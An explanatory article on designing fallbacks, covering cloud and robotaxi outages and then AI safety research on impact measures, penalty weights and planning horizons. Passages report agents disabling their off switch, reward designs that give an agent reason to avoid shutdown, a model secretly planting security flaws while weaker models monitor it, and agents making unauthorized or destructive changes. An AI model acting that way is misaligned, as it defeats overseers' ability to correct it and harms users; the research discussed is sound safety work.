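The fault began in a program that kept the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, up to date. As a safeguard, several independent copies of the program ran so that one could fail without stopping the updates. One copy checked at the start that its list of addresses was the latest, but it ran unusually slowly and later wrote that list over a newer one. Another copy, which was removing outdated lists, then deleted the old list. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the automation could not repair the problem.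 Engineers restored the addresses manually by 2:25 a.m.

By then, the system that manages the physical servers running customers' virtual machines was also failing. It renews a lease with each server every few minutes. Renewal needs DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all and went into what AWS calls "congestive collapse". There were so many to renew that leases timed out before the work on them was complete, which put them back in the queue.

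Machines already running kept working, but customers could not start new ones. AWS had no established procedure for this state. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting selected parts of the system, which emptied their queues. All leases were in place by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the original fault ended.

The recovery then created a new problem, because new virtual machines came up faster than another system could give them their network settings. A health checker for the load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, put some of the new machines into service before they had those settings. The machines failed some checks and passed others, so the checker kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. This extra work slowed the checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers turned the failover off at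 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors stopped. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after the virtual machines had recovered.

The failover was a fallback based on the assumption that a failed check meant a broken machine. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove through failover. With this limit, some equipment that really has failed will stay in service longer.

### Backoff, retry budgets and load shedding

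Software engineers have several ways to keep retries from overwhelming a service. The table applies three of them to the server that can handle 1,000 requests a second.

| Measure | Effect in the example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backoff: clients wait longer before each retry, with some random variation | Spreads out the retries, but the load still reaches 2,400 if every request keeps failing | Users wait longer after a brief fault |
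| Retry budget: retries may add at most 10% to new requests | Load stays at or below 660 | Some requests fail that another attempt would have saved |
| Load shedding: the server refuses requests it cannot finish in time | The server keeps doing useful work at close to full capacity | Some users get nothing, and someone must decide which |

Backoff is the easiest to add, but if new requests keep coming at the same rate, it only postpones retries. It does reduce the load when each client waits for one request to finish before sending the next. Randomly varying the delay keeps clients that failed at the same time from all retrying at the same time.

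A budget gives a firmer limit. If a minor fault makes 30% of the 600 new requests per second fail, there are 180 requests to retry each second, but the budget allows only 60 retries. The other 120 requests fail, even if the server has room for them. A designer who knows the spare capacity can set a larger budget. In this example, retries could equal up to two-thirds of new requests before the total reached 1,000 per second.

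Refusing a request also takes some work. If refusing takes a tenth as much work as answering, a server facing 2,400 requests a second can answer about 840 and refuse the rest. AWS limited requests in a similar way during its recovery, and customers trying to start machines got "request limit exceeded" errors for hours. It also delayed background work in one service so that requests from waiting users could go first.

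### Robotaxis in a power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask the company for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and in some cases the slow replies added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

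Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. A single car at a broken traffic light can wait a few seconds for confirmation with little harm, but a city-wide power cut makes many cars send requests at the same time.

Waymo gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, so these numbers are invented. Suppose ten people can each handle two requests a minute, and cars normally send ten requests a minute in total. If a power cut raises this to 30, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes. Doubling the staff would prevent the backlog but leave most of them idle on an ordinary day.

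A cellular outage may also have caused part of the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, which Waymo's account does not mention. Either way, access to human help got worse when many cars needed it. If an earthquake caused many collisions at once, a car that waits for remote help after a collision, as Koopman recommends, could face the same problem.

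Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It is now giving them information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. This eliminates many of the requests for confirmation, but it also removes a check, so the company needs evidence that the cars can cross safely without it.

### What to check before approving a fallback

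The designer can start by listing what the fallback shares with other controllers, such as spare capacity, a voltage margin or a remote operator's time. For each one, the designer compares the supply with the total demand if every unit uses the fallback at once. On a power grid, this comparison requires a model. Albustami and Taha built a tool that calculates how much an action would raise the voltage at each plant's relay, and divides this by the rise the relay can still tolerate. If a disconnection would add 3 kV at a plant with 2 kV to spare, the ratio is 1.5 and the plant will probably disconnect too. In simulations, the tool flagged every event that caused further disconnections within the time the relays take to act. It needs good data on relay settings, which Spain's operators often lacked.

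Such a tool also has to produce results as fast as operators act. EPRI found that operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two settings on the direct-current link within ten minutes on the morning of the blackout. Grid analysis programs commonly run every five to 15 minutes, so operators can make many changes before they see a warning about the first. It is usually better to check the result of each action before taking the next, unless the emergency leaves no time.

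Next, the designer looks for single events that would trigger many copies of the fallback, such as a power cut, a faulty update or a voltage spike. Giving the copies different delays can help, because the first few may solve the problem before the others act. Spain's plants would have been less likely to disconnect at the same time if all of them had tolerated brief spikes, as the rules required. Each delay still has to be short enough to protect the unit's own equipment. Many alarms arriving at once are also a reason to suspect a common cause and to check whether the alarms are real.

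Operators also need to plan the order of restoration. A unit should not return to service until the things it depends on are working, and should not discard a working part before a replacement is ready. AWS's data-analysis service, Redshift, automatically tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired when no new machines could start. This left some customers' databases unavailable until the morning of October 21, long after most services had recovered. On Spain's power grid, several attempts to restart local areas from their own plants failed, and those areas had to wait for power from their neighbors. The panel warns that reconnecting lines with a lot of solar power too early can bring a newly restarted area down again. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote operator may have to free them in a particular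 order.

When responses conflict, one person or program should have the authority to choose between them. Lunar Trailblazer had two authorities that could order safe mode, and each copy of AWS's address program could overwrite what another had done. A single authority may fail, so it needs a backup, but the backup should take over only after the first can no longer act. Relays that disconnect a plant within a fraction of a second act too quickly for anyone to decide case by case, so the authority has to cover their settings. Somebody has to inspect those settings at every plant before the next voltage spike.

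## Scoring a fallback's side effects with an impact measure

The checks described so far find only the kinds of harm that somebody thinks to look for. AI safety researchers have tried to overcome this limit with impact measures, which compare the result of an agent's action with a baseline and penalize the agent for the difference. Ideally, the penalty would rise when a fallback overheated a battery or flooded a generator, even if no engineer had anticipated that harm.

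Most work on impact measures concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designers can easily reward it for finishing a task, but they can't list everything it should leave alone, so they would like one general penalty for disturbing any of it.

### The general form

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

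r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the task reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the resulting state. The baseline state is s′_{t+1}, the deviation measure d quantifies how far the actual state is from it, and β is the weight of the penalty.

With an impact penalty, a large reward can justify breaking eggs to make an omelette, but saving a few seconds does not justify knocking over a vase. Forbidding every irreversible change would prevent the agent from ever making the omelette. Fallbacks must also be allowed to do some irreversible damage, since a sprinkler has to ruin the carpet to put out the fire.

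### Three baselines

| Baseline | The actual state is compared with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that other people want |
| Inaction | The state now if the agent had never done anything | The agent undoes its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | The state now if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The comparison misses effects that appear later |

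Krakovna and colleagues built small grid worlds to show these problems. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as fast whether or not it touches the sushi. Under the starting-state baseline, a person eating the sushi counts as a change to the world, so the agent takes the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

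In another world, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent gets 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline the agent receives a penalty at every later step while the vase is intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. This is offsetting, in which an agent cancels the effects of its earlier actions to get closer to the baseline.

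The stepwise baseline penalizes each action only once, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But when an agent places a vase on a belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. To count the later breakage, the agent also has to simulate what would happen if it did nothing more.

### Two deviation measures

One simple deviation measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after a single irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In a third grid world, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can never restore the exact starting position, so this measure gives it no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where the box would be stuck for good. This flaw would matter a great deal in an emergency, because once the fault had broken one thing, any further damage would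 add no penalty.

Relative reachability avoids this by counting how many states the agent can no longer reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all N states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 otherwise. The score is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

Attainable utility preservation looks at goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward, and the measure compares how well the agent could still achieve them. In the version that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, the agent's reward becomes

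R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. λ plays the role of β. Dividing by the second sum keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The goals can even be random, on the theory that an agent that can still do many arbitrary things can probably still do what its designers wanted, even if they described the task badly.

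Relative reachability counts only decreases in what an agent can achieve. Attainable utility preservation also counts increases, because an agent can achieve more by disabling its off switch than by letting people shut it down, and a measure that counts only decreases would not penalize this. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the measures that counted only decreases, but not under those that counted all changes.

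### What the experiments found

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five grid worlds, each with one side effect for the agent to avoid. The side effects were pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Design | Side effects it failed to avoid |
|---|---|
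| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Off switch, vase |
| Attainable utility with the starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility with the inaction baseline | Vase |
| Attainable utility, counting only decreases | Off switch |
| Attainable utility, without simulating later steps | Off switch |
| Attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, counting all changes and simulating nine steps | None |

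The last design used random goals, and in a simpler version five were enough. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it counted all changes and used the stepwise baseline. On this evidence, the choice of baseline and whether increases count matter more than the choice between states and goals. But each world isolated one known problem, and the planning agents had a perfect model of what would happen next.

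*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a harder test, SafeLife. This set of puzzles, introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), is based on the Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors, so a small disturbance can spread across the whole board. The agent had to build or remove patterns without damaging fragile green cells, which its task reward ignored. It used a single auxiliary goal, generated automatically from random exploration. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

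| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% as many | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as many | About the same |

The experimenters also tried a plain penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On two of the three static tasks, this protected the green cells better than attainable utility did, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. The changing task is more relevant here because a plant or spacecraft with a fault also changes by itself.

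These results are encouraging, but the agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on. Some of the results are also hard to explain. Using four or eight auxiliary goals led to worse side effects than using one, although the researchers had expected the opposite from their earlier work.

### The pump as four states

The basement pump is simple enough to score by hand. If we treat losing the pump and losing the generator as irreversible, there are four possible states.

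| State | States still reachable | Score compared with the first row | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump intact, generator dry | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pump lost, generator dry | 2 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Pump intact, generator flooded | 2 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Both lost | 1 | 0.75 | 220 |

Relative reachability counts both kinds of damage, including the kind that a designer thinking only about the bearing would miss. But it gives them the same score, even though one costs ten times as much as the other.

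### When doing nothing is the disaster

The scores also depend on what the pump does when its controller sends no commands. Some pumps keep running until they get a command to stop, but others stop unless they keep getting a command to run, because engineers often treat stopping as the safe default. We compare the states after six hours, assuming that nobody comes to the basement.

| Action | Alarm | Score if the default is "run" | Score if the default is "off" |
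|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the pump | False | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stop the pump | Real | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it running | False | 0 | 0 |
| Keep it running | Real | 0 | 0.25 |

When the default is "run", the scores make sense. If the alarm is false, the pump would have kept the basement dry without any commands, so stopping it does harm. If the alarm is real, the pump would have broken down and the basement would have flooded anyway, so stopping it doesn't make anything worse.

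With a relay that defaults to "off", the generator floods even if the controller does nothing. The 200-unit loss from the flood becomes part of the baseline and doesn't count toward the score, so stopping the pump scores zero whether the alarm is real or false. The only action with a positive score is running a pump with a worn bearing, so any penalty pushes the controller toward stopping. Increasing the weight makes this worse.

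Krakovna and colleagues recognize this problem in their own method. An agent driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that impact measures cannot be used for tasks that need continuous control until someone works out how to design a safe baseline. One approach is to replace inaction as the baseline with a policy that experts know to be safe, though this takes time and isn't always possible.

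A reasonable baseline for scoring a fallback is the best response already in use. For example, Hitomi's thruster-based safe hold could be compared with its wheel-based one rather than with an uncontrolled satellite, because almost any response looks good next to an uncontrolled satellite.

### Rescues and cleaning up

Interference is undesirable in the sushi world, but a contingency action is meant to interfere with a fault already under way. Suppose the pump's default is "run" and the alarm is real, so stopping the pump saves it. Stopping scores 0 under a measure that counts only decreases, but 0.25 under one that counts all changes, because the pump is lost in the baseline and intact here. Counting all changes keeps an agent from disabling its off switch, but it also penalizes the agent for saving the pump.

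In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on a rescue that requires irreversible damage. Their grid worlds are based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal square quickly.

In one layout, the vat with the trapped person stands on the shortest route. Without a penalty for side effects, the agent rescued the person in 98.7% of runs, but only because it smashed the vat to take the shortcut. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. The researchers then added a reward for improving the other person's situation, which the agent estimates from its own experience of getting stuck in vats. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%. In a similar layout with nobody in the vat, the agent with both the penalty and the added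 reward left 99.2% of the vats intact.

The penalty alone did not distinguish a rescue from vandalism, so a fallback's reward has to include credit for the harm it prevents. Otherwise, a strong enough penalty will train the system to do nothing even when it could prevent harm.

Offsetting causes a similar conflict. A fallback should usually clean up after itself, for example by closing a relief valve once the pressure has dropped. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with simulation of later steps, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't remove that penalty, so the agent has no reason to close it.

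Suppose the controller stops the pump, a mechanic replaces the bearing, and the controller then has to restart the pump before the water reaches the generator. Leaving the pump off would flood the generator, so restarting it changes the outcome. A stepwise measure that counts all changes penalizes the controller for stopping the pump and again for restarting it.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using causes to separate good offsetting from bad. The agent should not undo anything that follows from reaching its goal, such as the rescued vase being whole, but it may undo the effects of the steps it took to get there. This works well for the pump, where the goal is an undamaged bearing. The rising water results from stopping the motor, not from the bearing being undamaged, so the controller may undo it. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, and Lindner and colleagues propose it as a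 direction for research, without an experiment. A designer who has already listed a fallback's effects and the responses they trigger has much of that diagram.

### Weighting by value

Giving equal scores to unequal losses can lead to the wrong decision even when the baseline is suitable. Suppose the owner compares each outcome with the starting state and picks the action with the lower expected score. Nobody is coming, and the alarm is real with probability p. Stopping the pump scores 0.5 and running it scores 0.75p, so the owner stops it if p is above 67%. The actual expected losses are 200 units for stopping and 220p for running, so the owner should stop it only if p is above 91%. If p is 80%, an owner who follows the score stops the pump and loses 200 units, when running it would have lost 176 on average.

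Krakovna and colleagues propose giving each state a weight, which the agent could learn from human feedback. Weighting each state by the value of what is still intact in it does not work here. The four states would get weights of 220, 200, 20 and 0. Losing the pump rules out the states worth 220 and 20, a total of 240, and losing the generator rules out those worth 220 and 200, a total of 420. The generator should count for ten times as much as the pump, but it counts for less than twice as much because both totals include the state in which everything is intact.

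Auxiliary goals handle this better. One goal can be worth 20 if the pump works, and another 200 if the generator works. Losing either item then reduces the attainable total by its value.

But a designer who knows that the generator is worth 200 can include that figure in the expected loss and doesn't need an impact measure. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this objection with a chemical plant. A measure that penalizes the mass of waste gives a better score to a reaction that produces a little toxic waste than to one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one still allows the toxic waste. They conclude that the designer still has to specify which changes are bad, and that nobody yet knows how to do this well.

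Turner and colleagues' success with random goals is a partial answer because it shows that a measure can protect things nobody has named. Random goals would not help with the pump, though, since nothing in the four-state model marks the generator as more important. A measure that uses random goals can detect that an action removes many options, but not which of those options people care about.

It therefore makes sense to enter known losses at their actual severity and use the impact measure to look for others. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high score as a reason to ask a person, which suits a design review. A reviewer can also choose a few auxiliary goals from what other people will need to do after the fallback has run, such as starting the generator in a power cut, getting a command through to the spacecraft or restoring last night's backup. If the fallback makes one of these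 much harder, the reviewer should find out why.

### Choosing the weight

Even with a good baseline and a good deviation measure, the weight can spoil the decision. Take the pump with the default "run", and suppose that the controller's only task is to save the pump, worth 20 units. Stopping gains 20p on average. The penalty applies only if the alarm is false and nobody comes, which has probability q(1 − p), and it is then 0.5β. So the controller stops the pump if

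20p > 0.5β · q(1 − p).

If β is 400, this is the same as the trigger rule worked out earlier, which gives a threshold of 75% when q is 0.3. Reducing β to 40 would lower the threshold to 23%, and the controller would flood many basements because of false alarms. With a β of 4,000, the threshold would be 97% and the controller would almost never stop the pump. The correct β is the generator's value divided by its score, 200/0.5, so choosing it also requires knowing that value.

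In experiments, too large a weight typically makes the agent do nothing. In Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which also ended every chance of achieving the auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for this equaled the weight, λ, leaving a net reward of 1 − λ. For any λ above 1, the agent never went to the goal. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

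A common way to tune the weight is to start high and reduce it until the agent does its job. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. Starting high is also less cautious for a fallback than for an ordinary task such as cleaning, because a fallback that does nothing lets the fault continue.

Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each design and kept the weight that gave the best true performance. They could do this because they had defined good performance in each grid world and could run thousands of episodes. Few designers have seen enough emergencies to choose a weight this way.

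### Adjusting the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the system adjust the weight as it works. Their penalty has the form of attainable utility preservation, but any score can replace the values of the auxiliary goals, such as a rating from a smaller AI model. At each step, the method does the following:

1. It compares every possible action with a designated safe action, a₀, and adds up how much each overseer's score changes: Δ(a) = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|.
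2. It chooses the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a), where U is the main agent's own rating of the action.
3. It observes the loss ℓ, which is between 0 and 1, and changes the weight to λ + η(ℓ − α). Here α is the loss rate that the user will accept, and η sets how fast the weight changes.

With a target of 5% and an η of 0.3, each failure raises the weight by 0.285 and each success lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel out when there is one failure for every 19 successes, a failure rate of 5%. If failures are more frequent, the weight rises until the system becomes more cautious.

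The weight cannot rise forever. Above some level, λ*, the penalty outweighs any advantage that another action might have, so the system always takes the safe action and the losses stop. This gives a bound on the average loss over the first n steps:

average loss ≤ α + [(λ* − λ₀)/η + 1] / n,

where λ₀ is the starting weight. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary has chosen. If λ* is 2.7, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the bracket equals 10. With a 5% target, the bound is 15% after 100 steps and 6% after 1,000.

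The guarantee requires that the safe action always be available and never cause a loss. The overseers' scores for every other action must differ at least slightly from those for the safe action, and the system must find out how much loss each action caused. Overman and Bayati show that a fixed maximum delay in this feedback adds only a term that shrinks over time.

They tested the method on 300 real software issues. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough patch, with the minimal patch serving as the safe action. Half of the time, on average, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The last column of the table, calculated from the reported figures, gives the share of issues that a system would solve if it ignored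 the ratings and chose randomly between the minimal and thorough patches, picking the thorough one just often enough to have the same rate of flaws.

| Policy | Patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved | Solved by a random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
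| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

By adjusting the weight, the method kept the flaw rate close to its target, as the theory predicts. But it solved only one or two more of the 300 issues than the random mix would have, a gain of less than one percentage point, so the ratings themselves contributed little.

The ratings helped more in text adventure games with ethical choices. In one game, a target of 15% cut the violation rate from 21.5% to 12.7% while the agent earned about as much reward as without oversight. The rewards varied a good deal across the ten runs.

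An adjustable weight also works better when conditions change. Overman and Bayati compared it with a fixed weight in a grid world where an agent had to avoid harming animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. Both agents caused harm in about 22.5% of steps, but the agent with the adjustable weight earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the other. In winter, the fixed-weight agent stood still for up to 33 steps in a row.

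Most contingency actions don't meet the conditions for this guarantee. When a bearing alarm sounds, stopping the pump and running it both carry risk, so there is no safe action. In the adventure games, which had the same problem, Overman and Bayati counted only the violations beyond those of the least harmful option. This count is close to the excess harm defined at the start, but it requires someone to know which option is least harmful.

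Fallbacks also run too rarely for the bound to be useful. With the figures used above, it is 105% after ten emergencies, which is uninformative. The method learns from failures, becoming less cautious after each success until something goes wrong. Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. It fits frequent recovery actions much better, such as an agent's retries, if each mistake does little damage and is noticed quickly.

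### Language-model agents

Overman and Bayati's experiments come closest to testing attainable utility preservation on language-model agents. That measure concerns what anyone would still be able to do after an action, but the overseers in these experiments rated only how suspicious a patch looked or how ethical a choice was.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version during later training. This discourages unusual behavior rather than large effects, so it may not discourage a command that deletes a database if that command is common.

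In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small model to work in a command line, with a penalty for each action that matched a rule against destructive commands. This model committed 0.66 violations per task, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on results. Both completed roughly a tenth of the tasks. In a separate test, a penalty without a reward for success reduced the success rate to zero every time, because the easiest way to avoid violations was to do nothing. Rules like these are easier to check than an impact measure, but they cover only the harms someone has listed.

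An evaluation can score side effects against a list of authorized changes instead of a baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The count does not reflect how much harm a change does. In an emergency, it could also include a necessary repair that nobody had authorized and leave out an authorized restart that caused damage.

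*Can You Undo It?* (2026) cites relative reachability as a forerunner of its own approach, in which developers declare in advance how reversible each of an agent's tools is. None of these studies calculates relative reachability for a language-model agent or tests an impact measure on one that is recovering from a failure. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, and a folder of just 40 files, each either present or deleted, already has about a trillion states. A practical version would have to check a small set of states or goals that somebody had chosen.

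## Looking far enough ahead to see delayed harm

Suppose the controller in the basement stops the pump, and an impact measure compares the result with the baseline one minute later. The pump is undamaged and the floor is dry, so the penalty is zero. The flood is a delayed effect, a side effect that appears only later. Comparing with a stepwise baseline six hours later won't reveal it either, because by then the pump is off in the baseline too. Whether a penalty or a planner accounts for the flood depends on its horizon, which is how far into the future it evaluates outcomes.

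### Simulating both branches

Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by using inaction rollouts:

1. Take the state after the action, and the state that would exist if the agent had skipped the action.
2. Simulate both forward, with the agent doing nothing more in either.
3. Compare the two futures and charge the difference to the action immediately.

If an agent places a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase breaks in one simulation but not in the other, so the agent gets the penalty while it can still choose to do something else.

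Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the values of all later states, giving less weight to distant ones:

(1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

V(s_k) is the value of the simulated state after k steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose a pump runs by default and there is a false alarm. Stopping the pump and leaving it running lead to states of equal value for the first six hours. After that, the values differ by 0.5, the penalty relative reachability gives for a flooded generator. The weights from hour six onward add up to γ⁶. If γ is 0.9 per hour, the penalty for stopping the pump is 0.5 × 0.53, or about 0.27, instead of zero.

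The assumption that the agent never acts again can be badly wrong. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but cannot prepare to land in the simulation. They suggest simulating what the agent would do next, for example by having it follow its current policy. For the pump, such a simulation would include restarting the motor before the water gets too high.

A fallback is worth simulating both with and without the controller's planned later actions, because sometimes a system does nothing more after a fallback, such as when its battery is empty. Suppose the controller plans to restart the pump after four hours, and the restart fails one time in ten. The loss is 200 units without further action and averages 20 with the planned restart. The gap of 180 units measures how much the fallback depends on the restart, so the restart should be listed among the fallback's assumptions.

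### Valuing a state by future tasks

Every simulation has to stop somewhere, so the designer must assign a value to the state it stops in. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) gives the agent an extra reward for leaving the world in a state where other tasks are still possible. The basic method draws a possible future task at random and simulates an agent attempting it from the current state. The sooner that agent finishes, the larger the reward.

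For the basement, the future tasks might be starting the generator in a power cut and pumping out water after a storm. If both are equally likely, flooding the generator removes about half of the extra reward. But if the method scores the state one minute after the pump stops, both tasks are still possible and no reward is lost. The simulated agent can also act, so it could restart the pump. Including future tasks therefore gives a better value for the state at the end of a forecast, but the forecast still has to run long enough to reach the delayed harm.

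The basic method also gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people's activities, since these can use up options too. A second version uses a baseline policy to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. The paper proves that in a deterministic environment with no task reward, no policy scores better than the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But the paper leaves the choice of baseline to future work, and a pump whose baseline is to stop would still get no penalty for the flood.

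Krakovna's paper proposes allowing all offsetting but rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that it does not undo the task itself. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. The reward could also be large enough that the agent ignores side effects of the finished state.

### What a short horizon does to the decision

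Even with a perfect model, a planner's settings can make it ignore the flood. The table uses the trigger rule for the pump, with a 0.3 chance that nobody comes within six hours. It assumes, as before, that a real fault destroys a running pump at once, so the planner always counts the full 20-unit loss of the pump.

| Planner's setting | The 200-unit flood counts as | Stop the pump if the chance of a real fault exceeds |
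|---|---|---|
| At least six hours, no discount | 200 | 75% |
| Discount of 0.9 per hour | 106 | 61% |
| Discount of 0.99 per minute | 5 | 7% |
| Three-hour horizon | 0 | 0% |

With a three-hour horizon, the controller stops the pump at every alarm that has any chance of being real. The discount of 0.99 per minute is almost as bad, though it seems to give later harm more weight than 0.9 per hour does. Over six hours, or 360 minutes, it reduces the weight on harm to 0.99³⁶⁰, about 0.027.

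A discount that is harmless in a small experiment can therefore be dangerous in a controller that acts often. Krakovna and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per step in some of their measures, which still leaves 82% of the weight over the 20 steps of an episode in their vase world. To keep a fraction f of the weight of a loss that occurs n steps later, the discount has to be at least f^(1/n). With one-minute steps, keeping 95% of the flood's weight requires a discount of about 0.99986.

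For known delayed losses, it is safer to leave out the discount and choose an explicit horizon, because the owner does not care ten or forty times less about a flood that happens later. Discounting is still often useful in training, since it favors faster solutions and keeps sums finite.

### How far is far enough

A planner doesn't have to predict everything that will ever happen. It has to look at least as far as the point where someone can next intervene, and then value the state by what that person could still do. If that point is at time H, the expected loss of a fallback is

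expected loss before H + expected value of V(s_H),

where V(s_H) is the expected loss from the best course still open at that moment.

The second term is easy to forget. For the owner who needs two hours to get a portable pump running, V is 0 if they first hear about the alarm after three hours and 200 if they first hear after five. A forecast that checks only whether the generator is dry would give both cases the same score.

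A visit or radio contact counts as an intervention only if someone can then notice the problem and do something about it. A forecast for Mars Global Surveyor that ended at the next scheduled contact would have been too short, because the misdirected antenna kept controllers from seeing the problem.

When the time of the intervention is uncertain, the horizon should extend to the latest plausible time rather than the average. If a mechanic usually comes within two hours but sometimes not until the next morning, there is a small chance of a flood that a two-hour forecast will miss. JPL's rule that safe mode must last two weeks without help follows the same logic.

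### Errors that grow along the way

Looking further ahead helps only if the model includes what goes wrong. The simulation of Lewis's safe mode ran long enough, but it left out the imbalance between the thrusters.

Small errors also accumulate, because each predicted state becomes the starting point for predicting the next. Suppose every step adds an error e, and the system multiplies any existing error by k. After n steps the total is

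e · (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1),

or simply n · e if k is 1. Over 60 steps, a system that settles down by itself, with a k of 0.9, never accumulates more than 10e. With a k of 1 the total is 60e, and with a k of 1.1 it is about 3,000e. The water level in the basement is like the middle case. If the true inflow is 20% higher than the model assumes, the water arrives after five hours instead of six. A falling robot is like the last case, so even a careful forecast of its motion soon becomes useless.

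Planning makes these errors worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a planner may exploit a model's mistakes and choose a plan that would never work in reality. For example, suppose ten fallbacks would each cause 50 units of harm, and the model's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 35 on average. A planner that picks the fallback with the lowest estimate is therefore likely to underestimate its harm, and comparing more options increases the bias.

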